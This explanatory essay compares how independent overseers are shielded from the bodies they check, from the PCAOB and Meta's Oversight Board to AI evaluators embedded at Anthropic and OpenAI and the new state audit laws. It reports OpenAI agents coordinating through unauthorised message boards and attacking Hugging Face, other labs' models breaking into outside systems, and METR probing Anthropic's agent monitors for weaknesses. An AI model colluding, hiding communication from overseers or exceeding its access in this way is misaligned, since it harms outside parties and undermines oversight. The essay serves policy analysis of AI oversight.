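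These rules did not stop KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, from learning which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential lists with him. According to prosecutors, a KPMG executive told Sweet to remember who was now paying him. Two of his former colleagues at the PCAOB later passed on more information. Cynthia Holder soon joined KPMG herself, and Jeffrey Wada was hoping to. KPMG used the lists to go back over the audits inspectors were about to examine.

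Someone at KPMG reported the scheme in early 2017, and the firm told the regulators and dismissed the people involved. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered staff cheating on training exams. A cooling-off period would have prevented the job offer, but former colleagues could still have leaked information.

### The PCAOB's leaders

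Sarbanes-Oxley allowed the SEC to remove a PCAOB member only for serious misconduct or failure to do the job. A campaign group and a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised challenged this restriction. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that it was unconstitutional. The Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. To remove a PCAOB member, a president would therefore have had to persuade commissioners he couldn't freely dismiss that there were such grounds for removal. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this left the president unable to take responsibility for the PCAOB's work. The Court struck down only the restriction on removing members, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners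 at will too.

The SEC has used its power over the PCAOB's board under both parties. In December 2017, under a Trump-appointed chairman, it named an entirely new board. In June 2021, under Joe Biden's appointee Gary Gensler, it dismissed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited applications for all five seats. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had urged Gensler to replace the board. Two SEC commissioners objected that the dismissal followed no standard that could be applied in future. Gensler's choice as chair, Erica Williams, raised the PCAOB's fines to record levels. In July 2025 Trump's new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed her out, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026). Listed companies owed the levy throughout this period, but that funding did not keep any of these people in office.

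On 30 January 2026, the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, as the new chairman of the PCAOB, along with three new members. One of them, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*). Logothetis took office on 10 February. PCAOB members serve staggered terms, which should keep one administration from replacing them all at once. But JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes such a change as "nothing new" when a new administration arrives.

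The levy did not fully protect the PCAOB's budget either, because the SEC votes on the total. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) welcomed a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, as a first step in returning the PCAOB to its core mission. The PCAOB cut the salaries of its members and highest-paid staff, and expected to end 2026 with 817 employees, 47 fewer than a year earlier, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Atkins had objected to the members' pay as a commissioner in 2008, when the chairman's salary was rising to $654,353. He had a point, because companies cannot refuse to pay the levy and somebody has to check how the PCAOB spends it. But the SEC could also use its control of the budget to put pressure on the PCAOB for other reasons.

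Congress can go further than the SEC. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The plan failed because it broke the Senate's rules on what a budget bill may contain.

*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) suggests that private auditors of AI companies could be less exposed to political pressure than a federal agency, since nobody could dismiss their leaders "by letter on a Friday evening". The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but that did not protect Duhnke or Williams, because a government agency filled their posts.

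### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts. No law requires Meta to submit to the Board. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following one could break the law, but Meta can reject its broader recommendations.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the company, then called Facebook, announced an initial $130 million to cover six years. The gift is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes.

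The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) set out the rest of the arrangement. Meta selects the trustees. The trust owns a company that hires the staff and signs contracts with the Board's members, and the individual trustees and the Board's co-chairs manage this company together. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all. Renewal is automatic if they want to stay and have done the work their contracts require, so they have little reason to please anyone as a term runs out.

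The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and the bylaws forbid removal over a decision about content. On paper, this is more protection than American inspectors general have. But the trustees judge whether a member has broken the code, and the code is broad enough to cover partisan public comments about a politician and breaches of confidentiality agreements with Meta. One passage in the bylaws requires a two-thirds vote of the Board to remove a member, while another lets the company's individual managers act on their own initiative if the trustees consent. That consent is a weak check because the individual managers and the individual trustees are the same people.

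Meta has more direct influence over what the Board sees. It must supply the basic facts of each case, but it can refuse requests for more information if it decides the Board does not reasonably need it, or for reasons such as privacy or safety. The Board cannot review posts on WhatsApp or private messages on Instagram. Before the Board publishes a ruling, Meta can check it for personal information but may not change its substance.

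An irrevocable gift protects only the money already in the trust. The trustees have to ask Meta for more, and Meta decides how much to give after reading the trust's reports on how well the Board is working. In 2022 Meta promised another $150 million, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair announced a "top-up" to keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Neither Meta nor the Board disclosed the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*), so outsiders cannot tell whether the yearly sum has gone up or down.

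The Board has not acted as if it feared losing Meta's funding. By May 2021 it had overturned six of the company's decisions to remove content and upheld three, according to Fortune (2021). In 2025 it criticised Meta's changes to its fact-checking, and Meta extended the Board's funding the following year. But restoring a single post does Meta very little harm, so the company has had little reason to punish the Board for its rulings. Changes to Meta's general policies could do it far more harm, and the Board can only advise on those.

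An endowment would end the need for top-ups. To spend $30 million a year indefinitely at a 4 per cent return, the trust would need about $750 million, nearly six times the original gift. Meta would then lose its financial hold over the Board, but nobody could cut the budget if the Board became wasteful or stopped doing its job.

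## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

No law required Meta to create its Oversight Board, and most outside testing of frontier AI models has also depended on the developer's invitation. The testers, usually called evaluators, are often small non-profit organisations. The best known, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), studies what advanced models can do on their own and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. In 2026 a few evaluators began working inside the companies, where they see far more than before, but the companies can still ask them to leave.

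### Testing by invitation

Evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model over a remote connection shortly before its release. They could set it tasks and study its answers, but they couldn't see how the company had trained it or what its own staff used it for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, describes evaluators' contracts with developers as custom agreements whose terms are rarely public. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers have also withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time to produce results.

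Some evaluators charge the developer a fee, which creates the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors had. METR's policy is to take no payment for its independent assessments, but it still needs the developer's permission to test the next model. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, an evaluator that expects to lose future access after a harsh report has a reason to stay silent even if the developer offers it nothing.

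Free use of a developer's models can create the same dependence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied who controls the resources behind AI evaluations, mainly in Africa. They treat an evaluator with a philanthropic grant as controlling its own resources, and one that relies on a provider's credits as only partly controlling them.

Remote testing also misses what developers do with their models in-house. Companies increasingly use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and help train later models. The risks depend on what those models have permission to do, who monitors them and how staff respond to warnings. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that evaluators need to be inside the company to judge these risks. In an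 embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the company's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running programs. The companies shared models and answered a detailed questionnaire. Any of them could withdraw or redact, but METR sent them the draft to notify them, not for their approval. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

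### One evaluator at Anthropic

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions, according to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*.

Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues report that the company fixed one within a day, and that some would have been very hard to spot without knowing its infrastructure. METR judged that none of them severely undermined Anthropic's major published claims.

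METR described the exercise publicly in general terms. The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of Rein's colleagues at METR received a redacted version. METR's public account doesn't describe any procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix a weakness. The two sides had tentatively planned a second visit, but Anthropic did not commit to one. Charnock and colleagues warn that one-off reviews let developers invite evaluators when they expect good news.

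### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of its agents found a way to cooperate without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

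OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI asked for one of these, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had handled its own investigation, what it planned to change, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The last restriction left a serious gap, because OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

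Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and raised the number of records to about 1,300. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth.

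The investigators couldn't question the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for each dataset.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Its three investigators relied on OpenAI for both the evidence and the tool they used to read it. The records were so long that they left much of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model misleading the investigators, but said it couldn't rule this out.

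OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. METR stated at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments.

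In a footnote about those changes, METR explained that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. This is better evidence of pressure than outsiders usually get, because evaluators rarely admit to it. Concern about future invitations was enough to affect how METR wrote, and nothing suggests that OpenAI threatened anyone.

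METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls METR's work a third-party assessment that informed its own analysis. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's document before publication and did not check its claims. A reader commenting on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by compulsion if necessary. METR thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both reactions are reasonable,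 because the investigators established a great deal about the agents but OpenAI had excluded its own conduct from the investigation.

### Commitments in the autumn

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, and demands for outside checks grew. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He said Anthropic would do this whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

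Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may see or what they may publish.

On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but Accenture still depends on it for the contract. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so any other business between the two companies may threaten the evaluators' independence more than the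 fee does, as with Arthur Andersen, which sold consulting services to Enron while auditing it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and had started talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

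Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

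These terms are much better for the evaluator than those METR accepted at OpenAI in July, which let OpenAI remove almost anything that wasn't already public. They still leave room for dispute, because Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a serious safety finding might concern either. METR could at least use its right to criticise a redaction to tell readers that something was missing.

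Other companies and evaluators have not yet agreed on what evaluators may publish. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 13 October on a dispute over what independent reviews would make public, and say the dispute already threatens evaluators' independence. Some of the developers' worries are legitimate, because a report that explains a weakness in detail can help an attacker exploit it. But an evaluator can usually describe how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it, as METR did in March.

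### What employees can tell an evaluator

Embedded evaluators also need the host company's employees to speak frankly to them. Staff may say more in informal conversation than through formal channels, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and may mention concerns they have not raised with management.

A company can reasonably insist on sharing its secrets with evaluators only through agreed channels, since it would otherwise be less willing to admit evaluators. But employees who fear losing their jobs over a frank answer may say less, even if the company does not intend to punish them.

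Charnock and colleagues also note that an evaluator's presence may lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. They propose protecting evaluators from lawsuits and retaliation. Employees need similar protection, such as a written rule on what they may tell an evaluator and a promise that the company won't punish them for following it. The rule would also help the company show that an employee had said more than it allowed.

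### Friends, colleagues and capture

An evaluator who stays for months may also come to see things as the company does. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic published METR's terms, which address some concerns about publication but none about social ties.

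Kalkar and colleagues are more concerned that evaluators and company staff often belong to the same professional circles and hold similar views about which dangers matter most. If they all concentrate on catastrophes, they may neglect common harms, such as unfair decisions by software that screens job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues see the growing use of "embedded" to describe independent evaluators as an early sign of capture, because it makes evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal.

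Charnock and colleagues accept that long stays inside a company could threaten evaluators' independence. They suggest rotating evaluators, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and imposing a cooling-off period before they join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They also suggest that evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review the findings from time to time. They think banning anyone with past links to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the necessary expertise.

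Their strongest reply is that evaluators who stay outside miss too much, and the March exercise supports this. The remedies will be harder to apply at AI companies than at nuclear plants. A nuclear regulator can post a resident inspector to another site, but METR has six people at Anthropic and few others could replace them. Off-site review works only if the company lets the reviewers read the full findings, which Rein's colleagues apparently could not do in March.

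Much of the writing in this debate comes from people with a stake in its outcome. Three METR staff members co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Rein commented on a draft of Charnock and colleagues' work. Their critics have interests too, since Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that promote or carry out other kinds of AI evaluation. A stake doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the field has few experts without one.

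### Can the host still end it?

A company can withdraw an evaluator's access in minutes, much faster than it could capture the evaluator. Gyges similarly argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Several groups have proposed safeguards for evaluators, and each should be judged by whether the company can revoke it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask a model whatever they like, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how their results are presented. The forum has since added conditions for embedded evaluators, including full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and no significant commercial ties to the developer.

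Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer should refuse a request only for a specific reason, and explain that reason to the evaluator. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it dislikes, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. Later, the most serious concerns could go to a government body.

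Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators should disclose financial relationships, and that people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors should observe cooling-off periods. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full, unredacted report.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the host can still do |
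|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's editorial control | The company rewriting a report | End access before the next report |
| Narrow redaction | The company deleting findings it dislikes | End access after a dispute over a redaction |
| No pay tied to findings | The company buying a good result | Decline to renew the contract |
| Limits on equity and commercial ties | The evaluator profiting from the company's success | Replace one independent evaluator with a milder one |
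| Access equal to comparable employees | The company showing only selected evidence | Withdraw all access at once |
| Escalation to the board | Managers burying a finding | End access, unless the board objects |
| Escalation to a government body | The company burying a finding | End access, but only after officials know about the problem |

None of these safeguards stops the host from ending the arrangement, though some would discourage it. Regular publication is probably the strongest deterrent. If readers expect a report every three months, they will notice when one doesn't appear, and the evaluator can explain why. Anthropic has also publicly promised access and compared its arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks, so it would find a sudden withdrawal embarrassing. These pressures may be enough to keep the arrangement going when a finding is awkward, but are less likely to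 be when a finding could delay a valuable model.

A company can also weaken oversight without expelling an evaluator, by answering requests slowly or by letting the strictest evaluator's agreement lapse while keeping the others. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so it could drop one and still truthfully say that independent evaluators work there. But having several evaluators also helps, because the others might find what the company hoped to hide by removing one.

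Charnock and colleagues discuss letting a developer block publication of an assessment's findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. This option might persuade hesitant companies to accept assessments, but it would let them suppress the reports that matter most. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee not to block publication.

A contract could give evaluators more security by borrowing from the rules that protect officials. It could run for a fixed term and let the company end it early only for stated faults, such as leaking secrets. The company would still need to cut off access immediately if it suspected a leak, so a neutral party would have to decide afterwards whether the suspicion was justified. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority whose decisions on access would bind both sides. They also want evaluators to have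 the right to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company gains nothing by withholding evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used this right in Iran.

Even a good contract has weaknesses. A court or arbitrator might award money, as the tribunal did for José Bustani, instead of restoring access, and an evaluator that takes no fee has no lost pay to claim. The company could also decline to renew the contract when it ended.

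Escalation to a government body would do most to weaken a company's incentive to remove an evaluator, because removal would no longer keep the problem secret. Charnock and colleagues think this will be hard to arrange while embedded assessments remain voluntary, since developers may refuse to admit people who can report them. They also point out that evaluators' records can become evidence in court. In one American case, a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that admits evaluators therefore takes on legal and reputational risks that its competitors can avoid by keeping them out, and more thorough evaluations increase those risks.

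## Laws that require or license outside audits of AI developers

AI companies can dismiss outside evaluators they have invited, but Illinois has limited that freedom for the largest developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. They will be able to change auditors but not go without one. Illinois was the first state to require this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

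California and Connecticut have chosen to approve or register private auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Two proposals in Congress would combine regular audits with federal licences for the auditors.

### The Illinois audit

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It applies from 1 January 2028, or from ninety days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

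Each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident such as a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. The developer must also publish a safety report with each new model. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements.

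The rule doesn't require the auditor to test a model, although DLA Piper (2026) describes it as requiring audits of AI models. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it faithfully. One advantage of this narrow question is that a second auditor could check the first one's answer, because whether a company ran a test it had promised to run is largely a matter of record.

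Several clauses protect the auditor's independence. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on what the audit finds. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so while shares clearly count, a large consulting contract may not. This would matter if Accenture, which already works for Anthropic, became its auditor under the act.

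The auditor also has a legal right to see everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. METR had no such right when it investigated OpenAI in July. However, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality. These limits are reasonable for files that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor without notes will struggle to prove what a document contained if the developer later disputes it.

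The auditor gives the finished report to the developer, not to the state. Within thirty days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe each redaction and give a reason for it. It must also keep the full text. Unlike METR's October terms with Anthropic, the act does not entitle the auditor to say publicly whether a redaction was justified.

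State officials have no clear right to the full report either. The act lets them ask for access to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that the state might sometimes have one, but nothing in the act requires the developer to provide it. The attorney general could probably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but the redacted passages might contain the grounds for suing.

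### What the act leaves to the developer

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses its auditor. The state doesn't approve, register or inspect auditors, so the developer is also the first to judge whether an auditor meets the act's standard of competence. The developer must hire an auditor "annually", but the act sets no minimum length for the engagement and no limit on how many years the same firm can stay. The developer can replace its auditor without giving a reason or telling the state.

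The act has no cooling-off period, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start work at the developer days later. An employee of the developer could also leave and immediately start auditing it, but the report would have to disclose the conflict.

Employees who talk to the auditor have uncertain protection. The whistleblower rules in the Illinois General Assembly's text forbid a developer to retaliate against its safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to officials, to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include the auditor. Other Illinois whistleblower law still applies and might cover some of these conversations, but engineers may not want to rely on it when deciding how frankly to answer an auditor.

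Financial audits have stronger safeguards. An American listed company that dismisses its accountant must announce the dismissal and disclose any recent disagreements with the accountant, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examines a sample of accountants' work. Illinois requires auditors of AI developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but has no equivalent of either safeguard. Kalkar and colleagues add that the standards and institutions needed to judge AI evaluators' competence and methods do not exist yet.

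### One audit year

A hypothetical audit in 2028 shows where a developer could apply pressure without breaking the law.

In January the developer asks four firms for proposals. It can ask each firm how strictly it would read the act's test of whether the company has "substantially complied", and hire the one whose answer it likes best. It can't promise a bonus for a clean report, but it can offer a fee too small to pay for a thorough audit, as Gujarat's factories did.

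An auditor may ask for test records and interviews, and the developer's lawyers may respond that some of the records aren't reasonably necessary. The act doesn't say who settles such a dispute, so the auditor has to accept the refusal, resign, or state in the report that it couldn't see the records. The last option is best, since the report must describe the information the auditor reviewed. A court might eventually decide the point, but the audit would be over by then.

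In summer the auditor finds that staff used a new model for three weeks before the developer tested its hacking ability. The developer's plan had promised to run that test on each new model before staff used it widely. The auditor has to decide whether this was a "material" deviation, which belongs in the report. The developer replies that the test found nothing alarming and asks to see a draft. The act has no rule about drafts. METR admitted that its relationship with OpenAI affected the wording of its August report, and an auditor hoping for another contract would have at least as much reason to choose its words carefully.

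The auditor delivers the report in October, and the developer publishes it in November with its own summary. The developer may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, so it can't announce that it passed without exceptions if a test was late. But it can mention the late test near the end of the summary and redact the details as a trade secret.

In December the developer decides whom to hire for 2029. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from this client and had hoped to keep it for five more years. If the report loses it the contract, the auditor forgoes $2.5 million. The ban on result-based pay ensures that its 2028 fee is the same whatever it wrote, but doesn't protect that future profit. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the auditor's reward for reporting is minus $2.5 million, so the developer needn't offer it anything to stay silent.

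A single three-year engagement that the developer could neither cut short nor renew would bring that figure close to zero. It wouldn't reach zero, because very few companies are large enough to need these audits, and they would soon learn which auditors were difficult.

A developer may have fairly little at stake in an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For every company the audit rule covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A low penalty gives a developer less reason to pressure its auditor, but also less reason to obey the act, since refusing to hire an auditor would carry the same maximum penalty. Bad publicity would probably hurt a developer more than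 the penalty, and dropping an auditor right after a critical report would attract bad publicity.

### California, Connecticut and Congress

Many of the other schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems or their developers. The idea owes much to Fathom, an American non-profit that campaigns for it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's IVO bill.

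Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, must decide by 1 January 2028 how an organisation can qualify as an independent verification organisation (IVO) and how it can lose that status. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year. Some summaries still describe an early version of the bill, which would have created a state commission for AI safety.

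No company has to hire an outside auditor. A developer that has been audited can cite the audit in court if it is sued over harm from its AI, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems, and the rivalry between their employers may stop any one company from writing the criteria alone, but all the companies might prefer criteria that are easy to meet.

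Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405, the same day. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of an AI system's internal controls that California law requires must first register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one of the bill's staff rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final act only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. It keeps a twelve-month wait before people who held a relevant post at a company can audit it. Accountants and their firms can follow their own profession's standards instead.

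In other ways AB 1405 protects auditors better than the Illinois act does. An auditor's report must describe any serious gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The auditor's employees can report its violations to the state without fear of retaliation. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. These provisions do not stop a client from replacing an auditor it dislikes.

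Accounts of Connecticut's scheme cite different bills because legislators passed it twice. It first appeared in SB 5, a wider law on AI and online safety. The Connecticut Governor's Office announced the signing of SB 5 on 2 June in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). HB 5222, a consumer protection bill, then replaced the SB 5 section with a very similar one (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). HB 5222 is now *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

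Under the pilot, the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes the original version as a four-year project that would let companies earn seals of approval. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the IVO most likely to pass them.

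Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

The federal proposals go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as a discussion draft from June 2026, would have IVOs audit frontier models twice a year, under licence from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would also override some state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the same department. Neither had passed when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the legislation in October. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce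 it.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Law, IVO rules due by 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration from 2029 | No, but auditors must register | Nobody, although the agency can strike auditors off |
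| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, pilot programme | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Yes, twice a year | Commerce Department |

A federal law could also change how developers are audited in Illinois. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal scheme instead, if the state finds that scheme's audits and incident reporting at least roughly as strict as its own. The federal government would then decide who was fit to audit the developer.

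### Private auditors after Trump v. Slaughter

Some writers want private auditors because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June ruling that lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, notes that one of the most popular proposals for governing AI had been an independent commission whose members the president couldn't remove. With that option gone, he sees a choice between an agency the president controls and a system that gives some of the work to private bodies.

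He points to two episodes in 2026 as reasons to want some distance from the president. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. In June, three days after Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered it to stop all foreigners from using them. Anthropic had to withdraw the models entirely, and said the order did not include a detailed explanation of the security concern. The government had grounds to worry about tools that make cyberattacks easier, but outsiders couldn't judge whether they justified the order.

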